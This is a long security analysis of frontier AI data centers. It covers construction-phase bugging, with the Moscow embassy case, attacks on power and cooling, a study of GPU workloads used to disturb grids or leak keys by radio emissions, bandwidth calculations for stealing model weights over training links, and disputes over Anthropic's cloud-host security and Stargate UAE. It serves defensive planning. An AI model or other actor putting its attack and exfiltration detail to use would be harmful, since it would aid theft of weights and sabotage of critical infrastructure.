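Microsoft is building a second facility in Wisconsin beside the first and plans to finish it in 2028. Until then, construction workers will come and go next to a running AI cluster. If the second project needs as many workers at its peak as the first did, they will outnumber the permanent staff by more than five to one.

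### Why a building site suits a spy

Hiding a device in a data center is easier during construction than after the building is finished. The walls are open, the power cables are exposed, and many of the cameras and alarms aren't working yet. An electrician can attach a small box behind a panel in a minute, and the next crew will cover it with plasterboard. Metal detectors are little use because workers carry drills and steel brackets. In a finished data center, someone hiding a device has to get past guards and cameras, find a place nobody will look, and supply the device with power.

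The workforce also changes constantly. The main contractor hires subcontractors, who hire their own, and a crew may be on site for only a few days. Guards at the construction gate see hundreds of unfamiliar faces every morning, so a stranger doesn't stand out there as they would in a server hall.

A hidden device in a data center could record signals leaking from the equipment, pick up researchers' conversations, or damage something when it receives a command. It could also add a radio to the management network, which would let data leave by a route that egress limits don't cover.

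Opening a campus in phases prolongs the risk, because some builders need access to the power, cooling and network systems that already serve live halls in order to connect new ones.

### How the KGB bugged an embassy during construction

The United States learned how hard such devices are to remove when it built a new embassy in Moscow. Construction began in 1979 with Soviet workers and materials. US intelligence agencies expected the KGB, the Soviet security service, to plant bugs but believed they could neutralize any they found, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987).

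They had misjudged where the bugs would be. Soviet factories made the concrete sections off-site, with no Americans watching. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that inspectors eventually found listening devices where steel beams met, reinforcing bars altered to work as transmitters, and a power source buried in a wall. Workers had also thrown wrenches, pipes and loose diodes into the concrete to confuse metal detectors and electronic scanners. NZPA's *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged* reported that a State Department official admitted to Congress that the plan had failed because the Soviets had turned the structure itself into a listening device.

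The same official said the government had known of bugging as early as 1979. A document kept by the Federation of American Scientists dates the confirmation to 1982 and 1983. Yet the Americans didn't stop work until August 1985, when the office building was 65% complete. They had spent $23 million on it by the time the Senate committee recommended demolishing it in 1987.

In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador the plans of the bugging system. The ambassador told him that people would assume he had held back a quarter of the devices. The plans couldn't make the building trustworthy, because nobody could check that they were complete.

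The eventual remedy was to tear the eight-story building down to the sixth-floor slab and add four new floors and a penthouse. The upper floors housed sensitive work, and the lower ones housed public business. The contractors needed top secret clearances, and armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland. Congress approved $240 million for the rebuilding. The embassy opened in May 2000 at a total cost of more than $370 million, compared with an original budget of $65 million for the office building.

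The Soviet Union was building its own embassy in Washington during the same period, with American workers. The Senate committee compared how the two governments supervised their sites. The last column below applies each difference to a data center.

| Soviet site in Washington | American site in Moscow | Lesson for a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Plans labeled rooms only as "office area" | Plans named almost every office | Leave the purpose of rooms off drawings that most contractors see |
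| Workers poured all concrete on site | Soviet factories made concrete parts unsupervised | Inspect factory-built modules during assembly |
| Inspectors checked all materials and often stopped work | Inspections were looser, and the schedule came first | Let the security manager stop work |
| About 30 supervisors for 100 workers | 20 to 30 supervisors for 600 to 800 workers | Concentrate supervision on sensitive rooms |
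| Strict badges and daily work schedules | No effective system | Tie each badge to a task, an area and a date |
| Cameras inside and outside | "Mishaps" soon disabled sensors and cameras | Investigate every failed camera |

The Soviet government supplied the workers and concrete for the Moscow embassy, whereas a foreign service targeting the Mount Pleasant site in Wisconsin would have to recruit someone or get an agent hired. But the Mount Pleasant site is much larger. Supervising its peak workforce of 3,000 as closely as the embassy's workers were supervised would have taken 900 people, more than the 800 permanent staff Microsoft expects once both facilities are open.

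### Keeping devices out of the walls

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* (2021) covers SCIFs, the US government's secure rooms for intelligence work. It advises builders to coordinate their security plans with the approving official before designing the facility, ordering materials or signing contracts. A construction security plan covers control of drawings, the shipping and storage of materials, workers, and site guards, according to SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a presentation for military engineers. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield noted that the 2021 specification was still in force after a policy change in May 2026.

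An AI company doesn't have to follow these rules, and it couldn't get top secret clearances for 10,000 builders. It doesn't need them for everyone, because the risk depends on the job. People who pour foundations can work with identity checks and badges, while crews who install cables, controllers, locks and racks need thorough background checks. The contractor should submit those crews' names in advance. A spy could easily come in as a last-minute replacement for a sick electrician, so any such replacement should work under escort.

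Construction materials need protection until they are installed. If the operator orders ordinary stock and picks items at random for the sensitive rooms, a supplier can't tell which panel to tamper with. Sealed containers and a guarded storage yard make it harder to swap items after that. Factory-built power and cooling modules are difficult to inspect because they arrive closed. NCSC warns that prefabricated structures advertised as meeting SCIF standards may not meet them, and a data center operator should be equally skeptical.

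Photographs of every open wall, ceiling and cable trench record what will be hidden once construction is finished. Taking one picture for each 100 square feet at four stages of construction would produce 48,000 images for the Wisconsin site, few enough for software to compare with the drawings. If a later search detects something odd behind a wall, staff can check the photographs to see what should be there before they open it. The photographs would also help an intruder plan a break-in, so they need the same protection as the drawings.

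Live halls should share as little as possible with the construction site. Builders need their own gate, badges and temporary network, with a solid wall between them and the running cluster. The operator's staff should make the final connections to live power, cooling and networks at scheduled times.

Before a new hall opens and any model weights arrive, the security team should search it, reload the firmware on building controllers, replace every password the contractors used and close their remote access. IAPS argues for building security in from the start, and the search costs much less before the accelerators are running. The Americans tried to secure their new embassy in Moscow only after much of it had been built.

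### Miles of fence, cable and pipe

A square 315-acre site has a perimeter of about 4.5 kilometers. If deer or blown branches set off one false alarm every two days on each 100 meters of fence, staff would check about 23 a day. Microsoft has bought 1,900 acres in the area, according to Lockwood. A single square site of that size would have a fence about 11 kilometers long, and guards would take longer to reach a far corner.

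Much of the equipment inside the fence is outdoors, where a mantrap at a building's door can't protect it. This includes substations, which lower the voltage of grid electricity before it enters the buildings, and cooling equipment, which needs open air to release heat. Some of the grid equipment a campus depends on may also belong to a utility and stand outside the fence.

Microsoft relies heavily on the local grid in Atlanta. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the supply is reliable enough that the GPUs don't need on-site generators, duplicate power feeds or an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries that take over when the grid fails. Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year.

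That figure describes ordinary faults, which occur more or less at random. An attacker can choose the point where a failure does the most harm and attack again after the repair. The choice is still reasonable for training, because a stopped run can resume from its last checkpoint, but an outage would interrupt service to customers waiting for answers. Microsoft's statement covers only the GPUs, so cameras, door locks and the systems that store checkpoints need their own backup power.

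An attacker who takes over the operational technology (OT) that runs the power and cooling can stop the cluster or let it overheat, though this doesn't give them access to the weights. Fairwater cools its servers with liquid because air can't remove heat fast enough. If water stopped flowing through a 140-kilowatt rack with 50 liters in its pipes, the water would warm by 30°C in about 45 seconds. No operator could diagnose the problem in that time, so servers need temperature cutoffs that work without instructions from the cooling system.

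OT should have its own network, separate from both the accelerators and the office. Equipment suppliers often want permanent remote access for maintenance, but the operator can instead limit access to individual jobs and record each connection. A data diode can send temperature and power readings to the monitoring staff without letting commands back in. Mechanical relief valves and hardwired breakers add protection that an intruder can't reprogram.

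### What Gladstone AI claimed about cheap attacks

Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. They had spoken to more than 100 specialists and toured a data center in November 2024 with former special forces members.

They redacted the methods at their sources' request. That was responsible, but it leaves readers with little to check.

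| Claim | Support given | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component | One unnamed special forces operator | Nothing, because the component and method are redacted |
| Repairs would take six months to a year | The site's unnamed security lead | Long delivery times for large transformers are public |
| Simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions | One unnamed special forces operator | An operator could hire testers to find out |
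| Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as backdoors | No breakdown of parts or manufacturers | Where parts come from, but not whether anyone has altered them |
| States were regularly stealing leading models' weights | Unnamed AI company insiders | Nothing; no theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025 |

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also reports that the investigators learned of an attempted attack on a similar data center, which would have knocked it offline for months if it had succeeded. The article again does not name the site, the attackers or the component.

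The price comparison overstates the damage, because the attack wouldn't destroy the $2 billion of equipment. If the facility has a useful life of five years, losing six months of it costs about $200 million. That is still thousands of times the attacker's estimated $30,000 cost, and it would be hundreds of times the cost even if that estimate were ten times too low.

The repair time is the most believable part, but an attack on a component with a two-year delivery time does lasting harm only if the operator has no spare. One spare transformer can replace any of ten identical ones, so an operator should buy matching units and store the spare well away from the others. Harris and Harris recommended that people experienced in sabotage operations review new sites during design, when moving a transformer costs almost nothing.

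Harris and Harris's claim about Chinese parts combines two dangers, backdoors and delays. A part that contains a processor or a radio could hide a backdoor much more easily than a length of copper cable could. Any part can arrive late, and Harris and Harris expected China to quietly delay deliveries of generators and transformers so that its own data centers could have them first. Buying from several countries helps with delays. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control everything from the mine to final installation. The Americans came closer to that for a few floors of one building in Moscow, but no company could do it for a campus.

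No US agency is responsible for leading the response to such an attack, either. Data centers lack the federal designation as critical infrastructure that would assign one, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### Computing loads that disturb the power supply

During training, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait for one another's results, so the power demand of the whole campus rises and falls with them. Microsoft describes these swings as a growing challenge for grid stability. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) examines whether a paying customer could cause them on purpose using only ordinary computing jobs, without touching the electrical equipment.

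A simulated one-megawatt local power system got 90% of its electricity from sources such as solar panels, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters. Inverters don't steady the grid the way heavy spinning generators do. When 1,000 GPUs varied their load together, current distortion reached 46.8%, above a recommended limit of 13%, and the system became unstable. In a separate simulation of the European grid, a disturbance involving 2% of the load spread until 81% of the load was lost.

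Both results are worst cases. The local simulation assumed that all the GPUs changed their load at exactly the same moment. The formula given for their power use also falls below zero in every cycle, as if GPUs could send electricity back to the grid. This produces a swing of 400 kilowatts, but a load with the same peak that only consumes power could swing by at most 250 kilowatts.

The physical experiment was much smaller, with six GPUs on an eight-kilowatt system. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but the UPS turned some of it into slower distortion that traveled back toward the grid. The result supports the basic mechanism, but it isn't evidence that a customer could black out a region.

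In the simulation, the GPUs made up about a quarter of the load. A quarter of the Wisconsin site's GPUs could be as many as 58,000, far more than a stranger could rent unnoticed. Malicious code in a legitimate training job is a more plausible threat there.

Microsoft already smooths its power demand with software that adds work during quiet moments, power limits enforced by the GPUs, and on-site energy storage that absorbs some of the remaining variation. An intruder who controls the training program might get around the software but would find the storage harder to defeat. Ji and colleagues also found that routine power monitoring is too coarse to detect this kind of attack reliably, while dedicated electrical sensors detect it much better. They recommended combining such defenses with checks for suspiciously synchronized jobs.

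The same experiments showed that a program could send messages by varying a GPU's workload, which changes the signals its equipment gives off. A nearby antenna recovered a 50-bit test message without errors at 100 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 2-terabyte model would take about 5,000 years, but sending a 32-byte encryption key would take less than three seconds. The radio shielding that Thiergart and colleagues propose in the SL5 draft is therefore more useful for protecting keys than weights.

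### A training link could empty the building

According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company spreads training over several campuses because no single place has enough land and power. The GPUs at different campuses have to exchange results at every training step, as they do within one building.

The campuses are roughly 700 miles apart, Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* notes. Light in a fiber covers that distance in about six thousandths of a second. The amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. A model with one trillion parameters produces one gradient for each of them, so at two bytes each the gradients take up 2 terabytes, the same as the weights. If the campuses exchange all of it in 10 seconds, the link has to carry:

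2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

An intruder with free use of the same link could copy out the full weights in 10 seconds. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would lengthen that to 23 days, but the link has to run about 200,000 times faster than the cap, so an egress limit can't protect it.

The operator can still keep the tight cap on every route to the internet and treat the link between the campuses as part of the internal network. The link should lead only to approved machines at the other campus. Each site's security depends on the other's, since weights guarded well in Wisconsin are also in Atlanta. Microsoft's network also connects the Fairwater sites to older AI supercomputers and its wider cloud. The company's descriptions of the network focus on speed and don't mention encryption or which connections it blocks, so outsiders can't judge how far an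 intruder at an older site could get.

### Encrypting 700 miles of cable

Microsoft has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, too much to guard every meter. It built some of this fiber new and repurposed other lines that it had bought years earlier and that other companies may have handled. Microsoft therefore has to assume that someone can tap the fiber, and make sure that a tap yields no useful information.

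An encryptor at one campus scrambles the data before it enters the cable, and a matching device at the other end unscrambles it. Both devices should change their keys often and reject any data altered on the way. Someone who taps the cable can then see how much traffic passes and when, but not what it contains. They can also store the encrypted data and try to decrypt it later, or cut the cable.

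The SL5 draft's two encryptors, from different suppliers, would sit in series at each end of the link. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer one encrypts the result again with a separate key. Separate administrators should control the two devices. If one account can change the settings on both, a stolen password exposes both, even though they come from different suppliers.

This adds a lot of equipment to a fast link. If each device handles 400 gigabits per second, a link of 1.6 terabits per second needs four parallel channels and 16 devices. If each device works 99.99% of the time and they fail independently, at least one channel will be down for a total of about 14 hours a year. Spare channels can cover those failures.

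Encrypting the link between campuses doesn't help if an intruder is already inside one of the clusters, because the encryptor will encrypt a stolen model sent to the other campus just as it encrypts gradients.

### Exchanging results less often

Campuses can reduce the traffic between them by training separately for a while. Each starts with the same copy of the model, takes perhaps 500 training steps on its own data, and then sends the other only the total change in its weights. They combine the changes and resume training from the updated model. The copies diverge between exchanges, so developers have to check that this doesn't make the final model worse.

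If a step takes 10 seconds, the campuses exchange 2 terabytes every 83 minutes. By spreading each transfer over the full 83 minutes, they need only 3.2 gigabits per second, which is 500 times less than before and much easier to encrypt and monitor. A thief could still copy the full model over that link in 83 minutes. In general, if the updates are as large as the weights, the whole model can leave over the link in the time between two exchanges. To make the copying take 23 days, as it would under the 1-megabyte cap, the campuses could exchange results only once every 23 days.

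Compressing the updates does little to slow a thief, who can compress the weights too. If the campuses compress their updates tenfold, they can reduce the link to 320 megabits per second. A thief who compresses the model 16-fold can still copy it out over that link in 52 minutes.

Even the slower link would break the SL5 draft's rules for a model that needs the highest protection, which require each weight enclave to fit in one facility and forbid any network between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback, could instead exchange gradients once a day on physical drives.

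Two campuses doing this would send 730 encrypted drives a year between them, and staff would have to account for every one, which Morgan Stanley failed to do with its retired disks. With 10-second steps, each campus would train for 8,640 steps between exchanges, 17 times as many as in the example above.

The two neighboring facilities in Mount Pleasant would meet the draft's requirements more easily than the pair 700 miles apart. Thiergart and colleagues require hardened, alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves its secure area, including encrypted traffic between buildings. An operator can install and patrol this conduit across a few hundred meters of its own land. The draft would need to specify whether two adjoining buildings count as one facility. If they do, a developer could roughly double the size of its most secure cluster without sending any weights off site.

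## The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

Microsoft owns its Fairwater campuses and decides who may enter them, but Anthropic depends partly on buildings, machines and guards that belong to other companies. It sells its model Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this dependence had probably put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy. The dispute was partly about what "insider" means and partly about how well the cloud companies' machines are protected against the companies' own staff, which outsiders can't check.

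### The argument in five steps

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the idea that a model's weights are at most as secure as the company hosting them. Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect Claude from corporate spies. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" once a model needs ASL-3 security. It listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.
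2. None of the policy's exceptions covers the cloud companies. One exempts about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can develop new zero-day attacks. Habryka argued that a host's own team wouldn't need such attacks, and that if Amazon and Google were on the list, far more than ten groups would qualify.
3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
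4. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the servers, for instance by having someone alter the access logs.
5. A competent team with that access could read the weights from a running server.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He didn't think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless, but he objected that a company should mean what it promises.

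### Where the weights are and who could take them

Habryka inferred the locations from the many cloud regions that offer Claude. This method probably overstates the number of sites, because a cloud can accept a request in one region and run the model in another. But Anthropic confirmed in its February 2026 risk report that its most capable commercial models were available through all three companies' ordinary cloud services. Only a version for US national security agencies ran in Amazon's classified clouds.

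One commenter disputed that physical access would let someone steal the weights. The commenter pointed to Nitro, the system underlying Amazon's cloud servers, which gives Amazon's employees no way to log in to a customer's machine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cited Nitro as an example of restricted operator access and noted that Amazon guarantees this in its service terms.

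Nitro should stop a curious administrator. It is a less convincing defense against someone who can open the case and attach equipment, since AI chip vendors generally don't defend against physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also distinguished between reading a customer's machine and using the cloud's administration tools, which can duplicate a service or change its security settings. A host can block its staff from one without blocking the other.

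Habryka's evidence on this point was indirect. Anthropic had helped write a paper on what confidential computing requires, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic's hosts didn't yet meet those requirements. But a design paper doesn't show what any particular host has installed, and a customer as large as Anthropic can negotiate for protections that others don't get.

Critics also found it implausible that an executive would order such a theft, since doing so would risk prison and enormous damage to the company. Habryka guessed, without data, that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

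A criminal gang could also bribe a technician to carry out the theft without the host's management knowing. The technician would have more trouble hiding the theft than an executive would, but wouldn't have to risk a trillion-dollar company.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's policy covered "internal employees," but a footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders," meaning those who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. Before May 14, 2025, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

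Anthropic called the change minor. Critics suspected that the company had dropped a requirement it couldn't meet. The change came eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, which fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

Suppose a technician at a cloud company replaces failed accelerators. She can open the servers but has no permission to read what is on them. Whether Anthropic promised to protect Claude from her depends on the definition:

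| Who counts as an insider | Does the promise cover this technician? |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff (Habryka's reading) | Yes, she is an outside attacker |
| Anyone who can get at systems that process weights, whoever employs them | No, she is a sophisticated insider |
| People with authorized access to the weights, including some at partner companies (Karnofsky's reading) | Yes, because she has no such authorization |

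Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, first replied that the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He later explained that he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights. He asked colleagues why the policy referred to access to systems instead, but still didn't know. He believed that Anthropic was well protected against technicians like this one, but said he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners.

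The two men therefore agreed that the promise covered the technician. They disagreed about whether the hardware would stop her, and about people at the cloud companies who do have authorization.

Habryka has the better case on the meaning of "insider." The footnote is attached to "internal employees," and Anthropic justified the change by referring to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft." Another commenter found that RAND's 2024 report also mostly uses the word for employees. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported a broader meaning.

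Karnofsky also argued that at Claude's level of ability, the main danger came from individuals or small terrorist groups, and that theft by a large technology company would add little to that danger. That is a good reason to exclude such companies from the promise, but Anthropic should have excluded them explicitly.

### Anthropic's reply and its later policy

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for clouds. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. That leaves several questions that only Anthropic and its hosts can answer:

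- Do all servers running Claude, including their accelerators, keep the weights in hardware-isolated memory?
- How many people at each host have authorized access to the weights?
- Does Anthropic receive entry records and camera footage that the host can't alter?
- How did Anthropic satisfy itself that each host met the standard? Its policy required it to document this for partners' environments.

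Without those answers, Habryka's argument shows that a breach was possible, but not that it was probable. A summary of Anthropic's documentation would be more persuasive than Clinton's assurance, and Anthropic could publish one without naming partners or revealing technical details.

Habryka suggested that Anthropic exempt the large cloud companies openly, choose another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider." Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification. But in February 2026, Anthropic still listed corporate spies among the attackers it defends against, and still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems, without saying whether that includes a cloud host's employees.

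Anthropic rewrote the whole policy that month. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place, so a breach should have had serious consequences. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For certain more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, but says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations on its own.

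The problem is likely to grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* relays the company's warning that it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as the company makes it harder to distill its models or otherwise misuse its paid service.

### Who controls what

Any developer that uses other companies' facilities faces the same questions. The table shows the usual division of control, though contracts vary.

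| | Own site | Large cloud company | Specialized GPU cloud | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Developer | Cloud company | GPU cloud or its landlord | Landlord |
| Guards | Developer, often through a contractor | Cloud company | Whoever runs the building | Landlord |
| Servers and accelerators | Developer | Cloud company | GPU cloud | Developer |
| Host software and BMCs | Developer | Cloud company | GPU cloud, or partly the developer if it rents whole servers | Developer |
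| Encryption keys | Developer | Developer or cloud company | Developer or GPU cloud | Developer |

A developer that runs its own site has its own technicians replace failed accelerators. At a large cloud company, the developer may never learn who opened the server. In colocation, the developer owns the machine, but many landlords offer a "remote hands" service, in which their staff carry out repairs for tenants who have nobody nearby. A developer that moves from a cloud to colocation gains control of the software, but people it doesn't know may still handle its hardware.

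When a specialized GPU cloud rents its building, the landlord becomes a third company involved. The landlord knows who entered the building, the GPU cloud knows which server went offline, and the developer knows which server requested a decryption key. An unexplained visit followed by a restart and a key request should raise an alarm, but nobody will connect these events unless the contracts require the companies to share their records.

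A developer that runs its own data centers no longer depends on a cloud host, but it loses a large cloud company's experienced security staff. For several years after opening its first data center, it may be less secure than it was as Google's customer.

### American and Chinese tenants under one roof

A developer that leases space in a colocation data center also doesn't choose the other tenants. Tal Feldman and Sara Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, warned in *Lawfare* in September 2026 that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings. A tenant or repair worker with regular access could hide a listening device near another company's racks or swap a component for an altered one. Temporary local contractors replace servers so often that another person carrying equipment wouldn't stand out.

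According to Feldman and Shah, colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. The share of capacity is more relevant to AI, because large models need computing capacity rather than many buildings. They expect more sharing in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars and American companies are also looking for space. Vacancy rates are near zero, so tenants accept whatever space is available, and landlords rarely disclose their other tenants.

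This makes the risk plausible, but Feldman and Shah didn't identify a theft that happened this way, or a building where a leading American developer shares a floor with a Chinese company. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024. It worried officials because it was near a nuclear missile base, not because of neighboring tenants.

Their proposed remedies address different parts of the problem:

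- **Rules on customers and weights.** The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that US cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI. This would identify a cloud's customers but not the company renting the next cage. A January 2025 rule would have required developers to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, though those servers could still be in neighboring racks. Feldman and Shah consider both efforts effectively dead.
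- **Limits on owners and equipment.** The US government can block foreign ownership of data centers or ban equipment from rival states. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing.
- **Minimum standards for sensitive AI projects.** These would cover entry to the building, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. They are the most useful of the proposals, because they would work against a spy of any nationality.
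- **Knowing the neighbors.** US regulators have little power abroad, so Feldman and Shah want developers at least to find out who shares their buildings. They also want the United States to support secure data center hubs overseas.

A developer can ask for a list of tenants before it signs a lease, but the list may change the next month, and a spy agency can rent through a front company. The lease should require notice of new tenants on the same floor and let the developer leave without penalty.

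### What a tenant can demand

A locked cage, a metal enclosure around one tenant's racks, keeps other tenants away from the servers if it extends below any raised floor and above any suspended ceiling. The landlord usually keeps access for emergencies such as fires and leaks, so the tenant still has to trust the landlord's staff. The tenant can rely on them less by installing its own cameras and door sensors and sending the alarms to its own security center. An ordinary cage isn't built to block radio signals, so a receiver in a neighboring cage may still pick up emissions from the servers.

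Leasing a whole building keeps out other tenants, but the owner's guards and technicians can still get in, and so can Habryka's executive. A whole-building lease adds little to the cost of a large training cluster, which would fill the building anyway, but it is expensive for a developer that needs only a few racks in each of 20 cities.

With audit rights, a developer can send inspectors to check the host's claims. Inspectors who come for a week twice a year leave the other 50 weeks unchecked, so some visits should be unannounced. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could confirm even where its servers were or what the cameras covered. An inspector could pick a serial number from the developer's records and ask to see that machine within ten minutes, leaving the host little time to stage anything. The developer would still have to trust the host between visits.

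Encryption keys held by the tenant protect stored weights from the host, especially if the key service releases the keys only to servers that pass attestation. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted that the cloud provider must guarantee that the hardware measures software correctly and that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. Amazon designs Nitro itself, so if Amazon's management were the attacker, Anthropic would be relying on attestation from the attacker. Attestation signed by a separate chip maker would be better, though the host would still have physical control of the machine.

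A contract can also require the host to report security incidents quickly, so that the developer can replace its keys. But the host can report only what it has noticed and is willing to admit. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks in the April 2026 incident, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so the contract should require the host to report unexplained events, such as an opened rack with no repair ticket, without waiting to confirm a breach.

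## Stargate UAE: frontier hardware under another government

An AI company can sue a careless American cloud host in an American court, but abroad the courts, police and intelligence services belong to another government, and people close to that government may own the data center. Both are true of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster planned for Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle were to run it in buildings built by G42, an Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

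### From one campus to several sites

The U.S. and UAE governments announced the project during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus on 10 square miles, which G42 would build and then operate with several American companies.

A week later, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a cluster within the campus. According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply the accelerators, and Cisco would provide networking and security. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) reports that G42 also agreed to pay for the buildings, but that the partners had settled plans for only the first 200 megawatts. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*,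 a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips as well, which would leave OpenAI owning little at the site apart from its models.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, disrupted these plans. Iran struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and in April its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the supposed site. By September the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. The first phase would stay near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack. The rest would probably be spread across several sites around the country.

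Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put facilities for military data inside mountains. Reuters couldn't determine how close they were to a final plan. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

Spreading the campus out makes it harder to disable in one attack, but every extra site that holds a frontier model increases the risk of theft. The UAE could limit that risk by dispersing computing power without storing the most valuable weights at every site.

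OpenAI's part in the project has become less certain. In September the company still hadn't signed a lease and the deal appeared to be on hold, according to *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, reported that the campus's first phase no longer went by the Stargate name. OpenAI told them it was making "good progress" in the UAE and declined to say more.

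OpenAI is still in the UAE, and in November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). In December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. Epoch AI estimates that this could power the equivalent of 253,000 Nvidia H100s, an older accelerator that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The full gigawatt would support the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, probably by early 2028.

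### What the chip licenses required

Nvidia needed US permission to supply the campus. ThePrint reported that exporters have needed licenses to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East since October 2023, partly because officials feared that China would obtain the chips there. G42's history of ties to China was a particular concern.

A preliminary agreement in 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that G42 would get a fifth and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized shipments of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Actual exports were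 far smaller than the agreement envisioned, and only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026.

Those licenses came with what the department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements." They also limited remote access to the chips from China. The US government normally keeps the terms of individual export licenses confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether these licenses required guards, staff screening or inspections.

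A new rule then removed the need for most of these licenses. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since July 10, lets approved recipients import advanced AI chips without one. The list of approved recipients includes UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Other companies in the UAE still need a license unless they are added to the list.

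| Question | Terms made public before July 2026 | July 2026 rule, for approved recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter the buildings? | None | No condition |
| Who operates the chips? | G42 and American partners; capacity reserved for large US cloud companies and approved providers | The recipient and all end users must be on the list |
| Who may use them remotely? | Customer checks, and limits on access from China | No specific condition |
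| What must the operator report? | Unspecified reports to the US government | No special reports; exporters keep shipment records |
| What may anyone train there? | No published limit | No specific limit, though general bans on certain uses and users still apply |

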